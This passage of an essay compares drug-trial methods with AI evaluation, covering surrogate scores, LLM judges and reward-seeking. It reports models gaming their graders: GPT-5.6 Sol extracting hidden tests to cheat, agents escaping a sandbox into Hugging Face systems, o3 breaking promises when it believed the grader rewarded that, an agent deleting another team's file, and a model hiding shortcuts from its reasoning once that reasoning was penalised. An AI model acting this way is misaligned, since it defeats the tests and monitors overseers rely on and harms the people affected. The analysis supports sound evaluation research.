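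Naboulsi also found a fault in the registered method for checking citations and reported results with and without a correction. The gap between asking for citations and asking for a long answer was 28 percentage points with the correction and 13 without it, so the finding holds either way, but its size depends on the correction.

Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven, because the study did not retrain a model with a changed reward. The explanation for GPT-4o's sycophancy has the same weakness. Preregistration can stop researchers from choosing a convenient prediction after they see the results, but identifying the cause would still require retraining with a changed reward.

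Registration may also be easier to evade in machine learning than in medicine. A developer can run an experiment privately, see the result and then register the prediction. A drug company would find it much harder to hide a trial, because trials need patients, doctors and an ethics committee.

### Unlisted harms and changing rules

The main objection to setting release criteria in advance is that a developer can list only the harms it has thought of. OpenAI knew about sycophancy but had no release test for it, so the GPT-4o episode supports this objection less than it may seem to. A better example is a behavior few people would have listed, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking. GPT-5.1 used a web browser as a calculator while presenting the action as a search.

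Medicine deals with this by combining a fixed test of benefit with open-ended reporting of harm. In US drug trials, investigators must promptly report serious adverse events to the company, whether or not they think the drug was responsible. The company must then alert the FDA to unexpected serious reactions that the drug may have caused. After approval, doctors and patients can report suspected harms of any kind. Deaths reported after approval led the FDA to restrict Elevidys.

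Open-ended reporting is also necessary for rare harms that a developer did foresee. Suppose a chatbot update seriously harms one in 100,000 weekly users. Among 500 million users, that is 5,000 people a week, but a trial that gave the update to 50,000 users would have a 61% chance of including none of them.

AI developers have begun to build similar systems. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes replaying past conversations with a new model in place of the old one. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI registered predictions of how often 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour would occur after release, and searched the replayed conversations for problems not on the list. In a retrospective test, this search would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. Calculator hacking was the only new kind of misbehaviour OpenAI identified in the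 ChatGPT traffic it analysed, so the test gives little indication of how many other kinds such a search might miss. The method cannot reliably measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

Reports of harm are most useful when they lead to a new fixed test. After incidents involving another new model, OpenAI paused staff use of that model and turned the incidents into tests. Its employees can also propose any safety incident for public disclosure, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. In April 2025, expert testers had noticed something was wrong, but nothing required OpenAI to investigate their concern before the release.

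The other half of the objection is that a developer can revise its own criteria, and open-ended reporting does not address this. OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it will update the document as its processes and legal obligations change. The Preparedness Framework also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting the framework after Astra had come close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

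That timing is worrying, because OpenAI could already see which model the rules might hold back. OpenAI did rate Astra Critical two weeks later, so it did not use the rewrite to avoid the rating. Developers can also have good reasons to revise criteria, such as adding a test for a newly discovered harm. Drug companies amend their trial plans too, but they must submit important changes to regulators and ethics committees, and public registries keep the earlier versions. An AI developer could similarly judge each model against the criteria in force when its training began, unless a revision made them stricter, and outside assessors could keep a dated copy of those criteria.

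Open-ended reporting also misses harm that nobody recognizes. A person whose chatbot has encouraged a bad decision may be grateful for its support and give it a thumbs-up. As in CAST, such harm might be visible only when randomized groups are compared. To make that comparison, a developer would need to keep some randomly chosen users on the old version and follow what happened to both groups.

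## Testing whether offline scores predict what happens to users

Comparing randomly chosen groups of users takes time, and a company that changes its product every week cannot always wait for the result. It wants to know which changes it can release based on offline tests alone, such as the fixed question sets OpenAI used before its GPT-4o update. Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, adapted a method from cancer research to answer this question in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026).

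Schultzberg treats each product change as a trial with two results, its effect on an offline score and its effect on live users, and asks how well the first has predicted the second across many past changes. Developers usually check an offline test by asking whether its LLM judge agrees with people about individual answers, or ranks models as people would. Neither check shows whether a change that raises the score will also help users.

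### Trial-level surrogacy

The method goes back to *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments* (Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues, 2000), which proposed judging a surrogate at two levels. The individual level is whether the surrogate correlates with the outcome across patients, as premature heartbeats did with death. The trial level is whether treatments' effects on the surrogate agree with their effects on the outcome, as they have for blood pressure across many drugs.

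Checking a surrogate at the trial level requires several randomized trials. For each trial, statisticians estimate the treatment's effects on the surrogate and on the outcome, then fit a line through the pairs. R-squared is the share of the variation in outcome effects that the surrogate effects account for, from 0 (no help in prediction) to 1 (perfect prediction). A single trial gives only one pair, which isn't enough to fit a line. Buyse and colleagues had four ovarian cancer trials, which were still too few, so they treated the hospitals within the two largest as separate trials.

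A surrogate can predict individual patients' outcomes well and still predict treatment effects badly. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of pathological complete response in breast cancer, meaning no invasive tumour remains at surgery after drug treatment. In 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those with a complete response relapsed or died at less than half the rate of the others. But the trial-level R-squared was only 0.03, so a drug's effect on complete responses barely predicted its effect on relapse and death. One possible reason is that doctors give stronger treatment after surgery to patients without a complete response, which can narrow the gap between a trial's arms. Critics objected that the 12 trials compared very different treatments.

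Survival without relapse has been a much better surrogate for overall survival in one type of early breast cancer, with a trial-level R-squared of 0.85. According to *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments*, agencies that assess whether health systems should pay for a treatment consider trial-level evidence the most important kind.

Prentice's fourth condition, that the treatment tells us nothing more about the outcome once we know the surrogate, concerns patients within a trial. Schultzberg proved that it can hold without trial-level surrogacy, and the reverse. The proof of the first part amounts to four equally common kinds of change:

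| Effect on score | Effect of each point of score on the outcome | Effect on outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | +0.5 | +1 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −1 |

Within each change, the outcome depends on the version only through the score, so Prentice's condition holds. Yet a new change is as likely to harm users as to help them, whether it raises the score by 1 or by 2.

Conversely, a score can fail Prentice's condition and still predict a change's average effect on the outcome. Suppose the score and the outcome are separate, noisy measurements of the same improvement. A change that adds 2 points to the average score then always adds 2 to the average outcome. But each individual score is noisy, so knowing which version produced it still helps predict the outcome, which violates Prentice's condition.

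Trial-level surrogacy is also easier to check in software. An offline test scores answers to stored questions, while a live test measures users, so usually no single case has both a score and an outcome. But each change to the system has an average effect on the score and on the outcome, and these effects can be compared across changes.

### Learning from past changes

Schultzberg's running example is a customer-support agent. Offline, a judge decides whether each reply resolves the customer's problem within company policy. The live outcome is the share of problems the agent resolves without passing the customer to a person or having the customer come back within seven days. The team has records of 200 past changes, each with an estimated effect on both measures.

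Both estimates contain noise, which makes the relationship look weaker than it is. In the example, the true offline effects have a variance of 4 and the measurement error adds 1, so 80% of the variation in the records is real. The true live effects have a variance of 0.09 and the error adds another 0.09, so only half of that variation is real. If the true R-squared is 0.6, the records will show about

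0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.24

A team that took this figure at face value might discard a useful test.

The team can correct for the noise by subtracting its variance, which it can estimate roughly from the sample sizes. Subtracting 1 from the observed variance of 5 and 0.09 from the observed variance of 0.18 brings R-squared back to 0.6. The correction is less exact on real records. In simulations with 200 changes, a true R-squared of 0.5 and as much noise as signal, the corrected estimate was typically off by 0.17, compared with 0.37 for the uncorrected one.

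Subtracting variances in this way works only if the errors in the two estimates are independent. Cancer screening trials can violate this condition. Some researchers want to judge screening by whether it reduces late-stage diagnoses, since waiting for deaths takes many years. But both counts come from the same people, so a group that happens to have few late-stage cancers will usually have few cancer deaths too. *Bias in Meta-Analytic Modeling of Surrogate Endpoints in Cancer Screening Trials* (Long, Roy and colleagues, 2026) simulated sets of ten trials in which screening had no effect. An analysis that ignored the noise found a significant link between the estimated effects on late-stage diagnoses and on deaths in 94% of the sets.

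Schultzberg found a similar problem in product data. When the two errors had a correlation of 0.5, estimates of a true R-squared of 0.6 averaged 0.98, even after the correction. A team should therefore compute the offline score from different user sessions than those that supply the live result.

The log can also mislead because many teams run live tests only on changes that did well offline, which narrows the range of scores. The correction may then subtract more variation than the log contains. In one of Schultzberg's calculations, it raised an R-squared of 0.6 to 1. A team can fix this only if it knows the rule used to select changes for live testing.

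### Ship, reject or test

Once the team has the corrected relationship, it can estimate the chance that a new change will fail to help users, given its offline gain. Schultzberg assumes that the true effects and the measurement error follow bell curves. In the example, the average past change raised the offline score by 0.5 points and the live outcome by 0.05, and the formulas give these predictions:

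| Measured offline gain (points) | Predicted live gain (points) | Chance of no benefit or harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 49% |
| 1 | 0.10 | 33% |
| 2 | 0.19 | 19% |
| 2.94 | 0.28 | 10% |
| 4 | 0.38 | 4% |

If the team accepts a 10% risk, it ships a change without an A/B test only when the offline score rises by at least 2.94 points. It rejects a change when the score falls by 3.02 points or more, because the chance that the change helps is then at most 10%. It runs an A/B test on every change in between.

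The shipping threshold is a version of the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest effect on a surrogate that lets investigators predict some effect on the outcome. Burzykowski and Buyse (2006) introduced it for drug trials in *Surrogate threshold effect*. In *Individual- and trial-level surrogacy in colorectal cancer*, Buyse, Burzykowski and colleagues (2008) calculated that a new treatment for early disease would need to cut the rate of relapse or death by at least 7% for investigators to predict longer survival. For advanced disease, the required cut in the rate of progression or death was 14%, but it rose to 23% when they left out one of the ten trials, which had 150 patients.

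Most changes still need a live test under this rule. With an R-squared of 0.6, the rule ships 14% of changes, rejects 6% and sends the other 80% to a live test. With an R-squared of 0.9, the threshold falls to 1.85 points and the rule decides 43% of changes without a live test. With 0.3, it decides only 3%. A more precise offline test also lowers the threshold. In the main example, halving the test's error lowers it to 2.36 points.

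In the main example, about 5% of the changes the team ships would fail to help, because many clear the threshold by a wide margin. But this assumes the team knows the true relationship between offline scores and user outcomes, which in practice it has to estimate. With a 5% risk limit, the actual failure rate exceeded the limit in 20% of simulations when the team had records of 100 changes, and in 6% when it had records of 400.

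The rule limits how often a shipped change fails to help, but not how much damage a bad one does. It treats a loss of 0.01 points the same as a very large loss. It also counts any gain as a success, however small, which is the problem the FDA had with gefapixant. A team could count only worthwhile gains as successes, but the threshold would then be higher and fewer changes would meet it.

### When the judge misreads the new version

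An LLM judge does little harm here if its error rates are the same on both versions. Suppose it passes 90% of good replies (its sensitivity) and fails 95% of bad ones (its specificity). Every measured difference then shrinks to 85% of its true size, so a real gain of 2.0 points appears as 1.7. If the error rates are also the same across all changes, the differences in past records shrink by the same factor and R-squared stays the same.

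The comparison becomes unreliable when the judge's accuracy differs between versions. For example, the old version might resolve 63% of problems and the new one 65%, while the judge's sensitivity is 90% on old replies but 87% on new ones, perhaps because the new version writes in an unfamiliar style.

| | Good replies that pass | Bad replies that pass | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 0.90 × 63% = 56.70% | 0.05 × 37% = 1.85% | 58.55% |
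| New version | 0.87 × 65% = 56.55% | 0.05 × 35% = 1.75% | 58.30% |

A real gain of 2.0 points appears as a loss of 0.25. Adding test questions would reduce the random error in this estimate but not the bias. If the team knows that the judge's sensitivity and specificity differ by at most three points between versions, but not in which direction, the true effect could be anything from a loss of 3.8 points to a gain of 3.2.

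The sleep tracker would fail in the same way if a sedative changed its error. For LLM judges, one known cause is their preference for their own writing. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found another possible cause. In the study, seven judges checked scientific claims for overstatement before and after edits. The judges kept their verdict 94.5% of the time when an edit changed only the wording, but changed it only 31.9% of the time when human annotators confirmed that the correct verdict had changed. They were also 12 percentage points better at noticing that a claim now covered more cases than that it was now more certain. A judge that would catch other faults might therefore miss a new version's overstated confidence.

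The team can measure the difference by having people label replies from both versions, but a rough calculation suggests that it would need about 1,800 good replies from each version for an 80% chance of detecting a three-point gap in sensitivity. For a product with many users, an ordinary A/B test may well be cheaper.

### Random audits

After the team starts shipping high-scoring changes without live tests, it no longer sees what those changes do to users. The remaining A/B tests cover only middling scores, so their results won't change if high scores stop bringing benefits while middling ones still do. Schultzberg proved that no analysis of the remaining data can detect a failure confined to the scores at which the team ships changes untested. Overoptimization would be most likely to appear at those scores.

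The remedy is to run live tests on a random sample of the changes that already qualify for shipping. The sample needs to be random because a team that audited only the changes it doubted would learn little about the rest. In the support example, shipped changes should raise the live outcome by 0.38 points on average, so a much lower average among the audited changes would reveal a problem. An audit need not delay a release, since the team can give most users the new version and keep a small group on the old one.

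Schultzberg simulated a team that considers 150 changes in each period. From the seventh period, true offline gains beyond 2 points began to reduce the benefit to users. Without audits, the team kept shipping about 19 changes a period, and 31% of them failed to help, three times the promised limit. A monitor that used only the ordinary A/B tests detected the problem in 1.7% of the simulations. When the team audited 40% of the changes it would have shipped, it detected the problem in 96% of them, typically after three and a half periods. From the seventh period onward, the team shipped 23 bad changes with audits, compared with 59 without.

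Auditing 40% is a lot, and the team still shipped 23 bad changes. Schultzberg does not settle which rate is best. A lower rate would also work eventually, but the team would ship more bad changes first. Accelerated approval is stricter in principle, because it requires a confirmatory trial of every drug. Audits test the rule and leave most individual changes unconfirmed, which is easier to accept for a support agent than for a medicine.

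### Clear headlines and clicks

Schultzberg's only test on real data used headlines from Upworthy, a news site that showed readers different headlines for the same article and counted clicks. GPT-4o mini rated how clearly each headline in 183 pairs told readers what they would get. The live outcome was the share of readers who clicked.

R-squared was 0.023 after the correction for noise. Under the rule, a new headline would have shipped only if it gained at least 134 points for clarity, which is impossible on a 100-point scale, so none would have shipped. An estimated 93% of the variation in clarity effects and 74% in click effects was real, so noise does not explain the weak link. The pairs fell into ten types of change, such as adding or dropping a particular feature, but each type had only 9 to 27 pairs, too few to show whether clarity predicted clicks within any type.

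The weak relationship is unsurprising, since a headline can attract clicks by hiding the point of the story. Schultzberg used this mismatch to show that a precise score can be useless for predicting the outcome, and that the rule then relies on live tests. This check is useful but easy. A harder test would use the rule to ship some changes in a real product, then check with A/B tests whether most of them helped. The only evidence that the rule works in that situation comes from simulations.

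It is also unclear from this example which measure was closer to the target outcome, because readers may be better served by a clear headline they choose not to click than by one they click.

### Calibrating the judge against a better one

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) addresses the narrower problem of estimating the quality of each version's answers without paying for an expensive grade on every one. A cheap judge scores all the answers, and a better grader also scores a small share of them. The developer uses the answers with both scores to fit a curve that converts the cheap judge's score into the score expected from the better grader. The curve can also account for length, since judges often favour long answers.

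The developer then audits each new version, because the judge's errors can differ between versions. The better grader scores perhaps 50 to 200 of the new version's answers. If the converted scores are higher or lower than the better grader's on average, the curve does not fit that version, and the developer has to refit it or stop quoting a quality figure.

Landesberg and Narayan tried the method on 4,961 chatbot requests and five versions of a system. GPT-4.1 nano was the cheap judge, and GPT-5 was the better grader at about 16 times the price. When GPT-5 graded 5% of the answers, the method put pairs of versions in the right order 99% of the time, at a fourteenth of the full cost. The average across all the sample sizes and grading shares they tried was 94%.

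The uncalibrated judge already scored 91%, so calibration improved the ranking only modestly. It improved the uncertainty estimates much more. The 95% intervals from raw judge scores never contained the true value, while the best calibrated intervals contained it about 95% of the time. The audit also flagged a version designed to give unhelpful answers, which the calibrated judge had overrated by 0.31 on a 0-to-1 scale. In a separate coding test, the audit showed that GPT-4o mini overrated its own work.

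Passing the audit shows only that the errors average out to about zero. A judge could overrate a version's medical answers and underrate its recipes by the same amount and still pass. GPT-5's ratings are also a proxy, although the method would work equally well with human grades or business results. Calibration could give a team a better offline score to use in Schultzberg's rule, but the team would still need to check against past changes whether gains on that score lead to gains for users.

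### When past changes do not resemble the next one

The strongest assumption in Schultzberg's method is that the next change comes from the same population as the past ones. Even surrogates that passed a trial-level test can lose their value as medical practice changes. In advanced colorectal cancer, progression-free survival had a trial-level R-squared of 0.98 in ten earlier trials, but only 0.46 in a later, much larger set. Buyse and colleagues suggest that newer treatments available after progression may have weakened the link.

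Product records mix different kinds of changes. Schultzberg simulated two classes, one meant to resemble small prompt edits and the other meant to resemble replacing the whole model. The R-squared was 0.72 for the first class, 0.02 for the second, and 0.27 for the two combined. When a team applied a rule fitted to the combined data to model replacements, with a 5% risk limit, 10.6% of the replacements it shipped failed to help. If one class of changes tends to raise both measures and another tends to lower both, the combined records can even show a strong link when the score predicts nothing within either class.

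Teams therefore need to define their classes of changes before looking at the results. But a narrower class contains fewer past changes, and the GPT-4o update would have been hard to place in any class because it combined several changes.

The live metric may also be a poor guide to the target outcome, as thumbs-up ratings were for that update. Suppose an offline score has an R-squared of 0.6 with a live metric, and the metric has an R-squared of 0.6 with lasting benefit to users. If the score is related to that benefit only through the metric, its R-squared with the benefit is 0.36. Longer randomized comparisons would reduce this problem, but a company would need to run them for many changes to learn how well the score predicts lasting benefit.

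### What a training run would need

Schultzberg's rule applies to finished changes. It still works if a team makes 100 changes and picks the one with the highest score, because the predicted benefit already allows for luck in the score. This holds only if the relationship between score and benefit is the same at very high scores, where there are few past changes to learn from. Rerunning the offline test on the same change until it passes would make the rule unreliable, because luck would then inflate the recorded score more than the formula assumes.

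Training against the score is a bigger departure from past changes because it searches for whatever raises the score, including methods that none of those changes used, such as inventing vital signs. Records of engineers' prompt edits would be poor evidence about a model that has been updated thousands of times to raise a judge's score.

To apply the method, a developer could treat each complete training run as one trial. The past runs would need to have used the same kind of judge and about the same optimization pressure as the next one. For each run, the developer would compare the finished model with its starting version on the training score and, in a randomized test, on an outcome not used in training. People would also need to label answers from both versions to check whether the judge's accuracy had changed.

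The main obstacle would be collecting enough training runs. A developer can afford hundreds of runs only with small models, and would then have to assume that large models behave the same way. Saved versions from one run are cheaper, but they share the same data and chance events, so 50 of them provide far less evidence than 50 separate runs. They could still show roughly how much optimization it takes before offline scores stop predicting what happens to users.

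In coding, outcomes can be measured without live users. In *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), AI agents wrote tests meant to detect known software bugs. The researchers hid the real fixes from the agents and the judges, then used those fixes to check each test. A good test had to fail on the faulty program, pass once the bug was fixed, and keep failing after an unrelated change. The agents could see whether a test ran and failed on the faulty program, but only 29% of the tests that did so met the full standard.

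Yan and colleagues then asked whether a judge's rating of an agent's work improved predictions of the hidden result that already used the visible result and the cost of the work. Ratings from four judges with 4 to 14 billion parameters gave no clear improvement. Ratings from a judge with 32 billion parameters raised the chance of ranking a good test above a bad one by 5 percentage points. When the researchers also told that judge the visible result, its ratings alone became 10 points better at this ranking, but much of that gain would come from information the developer already had.

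These results concern individual attempts, so they do not establish trial-level surrogacy. A developer could use the same hidden check to investigate it. They would train many small models against a judge and see whether the runs with the largest gains in the judge's score also had the largest gains in tests that met the full standard.

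## Models that learn what their grader rewards

The comparison between drugs and models is weakest here because a policy, unlike a drug in a trial, can change in response to how it is measured. Training moves the policy towards whatever raises the score, and the policy may also learn about where the score comes from.

### A boat race without a finish

Specification gaming means scoring well on the stated objective in a way its designers did not intend. An agent can do this without knowing anything about the scoring system. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known early case, in which an agent learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners.

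Players of the boat-racing game CoastRunners are supposed to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI assumed the points would reflect racing ability and included the game in an internal benchmark. An agent trained on the game found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored 20% more on average than human players.

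The game counted the targets correctly, and luck does not explain the result. The measure itself was at fault, because it gave more points for circling than for finishing. Google DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward, a bonus for steps on the way to a goal, and explains that such bonuses can change which policy is best unless they are potential-based. In the simplest version of a potential-based reward, each position on the course has a fixed value, and the agent earns only the change in value:

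reward for a move = value of new position − value of old position

A boat that circles back to where it began then earns nothing, because its gains and losses cancel.

Anyone who watched the boat for a minute could see what was wrong. Shortcuts are harder to spot in the long programs that newer models write.

### A coding model that exploited hidden tests

METR (2026) encountered a modern version of the problem when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release. METR uses software tasks to estimate a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids as cheating.

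METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to uncover information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended mostly on how it treated the cheating attempts.

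| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the tasks' reliable range |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. Its usual rule settled how to score a cheating attempt it had found, but not whether it had found them all. (OpenAI had to approve the published report. METR says the review did not change its conclusions.)

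The consequences can go beyond a wrong score. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that in July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents looking for answers to a cybersecurity test broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Cases like these don't reveal what the model has learned. It may have picked up a narrow habit, such as skipping difficult tests, without representing a grader at all. Or it may have learned something general about graders that it acts on in many settings. A narrow habit should mostly appear in tasks like the ones where the model learned it. A model that has learned about graders in general could behave well wherever it detects one and differently elsewhere.

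### Teaching o3 that its grader and its users disagree

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. "Belief" here means information that the model has absorbed and that affects its behaviour.

When the grader rewards what the developers intended, a reward-seeking model and a well-behaved one do the same thing, so ordinary tests cannot distinguish them. Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI therefore taught models that the grader rewarded something different from what other people wanted.

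The researchers trained each model further on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and transcripts, that presented the grader's preferences as established fact. They did not state the disagreement in the prompt because models sometimes identify such a conflict as a test. The documents described what the grader rewarded but never showed a model acting on it, so imitation could not explain the results.

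Most of the preferences concerned coding style, where neither choice is right, such as single or double quotation marks. One copy of the model learned that the grader preferred single quotes and users preferred double. Another copy learned the reverse. The researchers compared the copies:

gap = (rate of single quotes when the grader prefers them) − (rate of single quotes when users prefer them)

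A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference over the users'. The documents had to describe both preferences, because a model that learned only the grader's might infer that users shared it. For most comparisons, the researchers converted the rates to log-odds so that differences near 0% or 100% would still be visible.

They first tried the method on three models, which they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. It usually did so on three other sets of tasks too, although the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on those.

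The main experiment used four saved versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from successive stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. The researchers retrained each version 36 times, once for each combination of three coding styles, two directions of disagreement, and six pairings of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law, which served as a control.

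Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against each of the other three parties. Gaps between the other parties, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little. This is evidence against the idea that later versions simply absorbed the documents better, because that should have widened every gap. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks but mixed on the other two, and the researchers don't know why.

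A second experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task. The documents said the grader valued one of these and OpenAI's leadership valued the other.

| Version of o3 | Broke promise when taught that the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke promise when taught that the grader rewards honesty |
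|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Changing what the model had learned about the grader multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early version and about 68 in the late one. The late version followed the grader's preference whether that meant breaking the promise or keeping it. When the documents said that leadership wanted the task finished but the grader wanted honesty, the late version kept its promise 91% of the time.

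The late version broke the promise about as often before it had seen any of the documents, so the 87% does not mean that the documents made it dishonest. They did show that its honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. The pattern held in a second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify regulatory reports.

The change would have been less clear from reading the model's reasoning. On another set of tests, the early and late versions both discussed their graders in about 30% of transcripts.

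Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained by rewarding code that passed tests. Both had learned to alter the tests. On one coding-style choice, the average gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points for Redwood's version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the gaps were 15 and 2 points. The invented documents did not mention altering tests, so training seems to have taught these models more than that one behaviour. InternetUA describes a similar finding by Anthropic in August 2026, that models which learned to cheat in training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

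The o3 result comes from one training run of one model, mostly on short coding tasks, and it may not apply to models that have had safety training. The method also requires extra training, which changes the model being measured and could have side effects. The researchers needed many attempts to find documents that worked, so a small gap in a new model might mean only that the documents had little influence on its behaviour.

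### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

A trait can spread in training without anyone rewarding it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how selection changes a population. For a policy's outputs, the equation can take this form:

change in average trait = covariance of the trait with (new probability / old probability)

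Suppose half of a model's answers are good, and an update makes good answers 1.2 times as likely and the others 0.8 times as likely. If the model considers what the grader will check in 30% of the good answers but only 10% of the others, the share of all answers in which it does so rises from 20% to 22%. The update rewards only good answers, but this behavior spreads because it was more common in those answers.

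*Trait Hitchhiking* demonstrates this in a small artificial policy rewarded only for the quality of its actions. Traits became more common if they accompanied good actions and rarer if they accompanied poor ones. A trait that no output displayed could not spread.

Another theoretical piece, *Physics of RL*, uses a simple mathematical model to study when such selection favours reward-seeking over habits that earn reward without any reasoning about it. It predicts that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely, and that enough diversity can make it dominant even if it starts out rarer. Van der Weij and colleagues make a similar prediction for a fixed amount of computing in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026).

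To see why, suppose a developer runs 1,000 training updates. A habit that suits one kind of task earns 1 point per update on that kind and nothing elsewhere, while reasoning about the grader earns half a point per update on any task. If all the updates use the same kind of task, the habit earns 1,000 points and reasoning about the grader earns 500. If the developer divides the updates evenly among ten kinds of task, each specialized habit earns only 100 points, while reasoning about the grader still earns 500.

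This prediction is awkward for developers because more varied training is a natural remedy for narrow tricks. In 2016, OpenAI suggested training an agent on many similar games so that it might infer that the goal of a race is to finish. Variety should discourage a trick that works in only one game, but it may also favour a strategy that works wherever there is a grader. The o3 experiment is consistent with the prediction but does not test it, because the researchers did not vary the diversity of training. A direct test would train several copies of a model with the same amount of compute but different numbers of tasks, then compare their gaps.

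### A penalty on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of shortcuts. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the figures in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026).

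During the run, wording about shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features that usually indicate a shortcut became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, every 100 at the start of training became 126 by the end:

| | Start of training | End of training |
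|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

A developer who tracked only the wording would have seen a large improvement while the problem grew by a quarter. The frequency of the wording also fell much faster than the number of shortcuts mentioned, perhaps because the model wrote less about each one.

In a comparable Google run where the penalty did not cover the reasoning, wording about shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. However, Google's evidence comes from a small run that was not part of any production model.

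The reasoning had been informative partly because no reward depended on it. Once the penalty covered it, training could raise the reward by removing the words that revealed the model's shortcuts, without stopping the shortcuts themselves. A drug company would make a similar mistake if it cut clinics' pay for each side effect they reported, because it would receive fewer reports without making the drug any safer. Collecting new samples does not make reasoning altered in this way informative again, though it can restore a test that has lost value through repeated use.

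### When fewer faults are visible

METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, but it was somewhat reassured because the model's misconduct was fairly overt and OpenAI had found and shared incidents from its own internal use. METR partly credited this to OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's reasoning. It said it might worry more if later models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to evade detection.

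Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports Apollo Research's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 had. The newer model may have been worse at recognizing tests, or it may have recognized them without mentioning it. A model can also recognize a test without knowing what it measures. Forkast reports that in about 70% of one set of samples, the model was completely wrong about which behaviour the test was measuring, so its attempts to do well did not work.

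The newest models show fewer faults. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan published tests of how often models' agents tamper with the scoring, defeat the purpose of a task or cross a boundary. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the tests used 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeated each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of such behaviour, at 0.8%, while the rate for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash was 62.8%. InternetUA reports 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

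Gray Swan judged what the agents did, so a model could not lower its rate by leaving shortcuts out of its written reasoning. The low rates may well reflect better training. But a model could also score well by recognizing the scenarios as tests, much as the late version of o3 kept its promises when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. The rates are good evidence of how these models behave under test, but weaker evidence of how they behave when nothing suggests a grader. Checking a random sample of ordinary work would help show whether they behave the same way there.

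### Who does the searching

A drug's chemical structure is fixed before a large trial begins. The board counting deaths in CAST did not change how encainide acted on patients. A well-run trial can therefore show what a drug will do in similar patients elsewhere. A reward-seeking model, however, can behave differently because a grader is present, and its behaviour is what the evaluation is supposed to measure.

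In drug development, people do the searching by choosing among compounds, doses, patient groups and analyses, and this can involve a great deal of selection. Screening 10,000 compounds and keeping the best can make a given kind of compound up to 10,000 times as likely to be chosen as in a single random draw. Training can select more strongly because its effects accumulate. If each of 1,000 updates multiplies the odds of a shortcut by 1.01, the odds end up about 21,000 times as high, and another 1,000 updates could multiply them by 21,000 again.

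Wahi distinguishes three processes: selecting from a fixed set of outputs, adapting repeatedly to a fixed judge, and changing the judge and the policy in response to each other. Screening compounds is mainly selection, although chemists also modify promising molecules and test them again. Reinforcement learning adapts the policy to its judge at every update. The third process occurs when developers retrain a reward model between rounds, and something similar happened when the FDA rejected Merck's cough counts and Merck recounted them.

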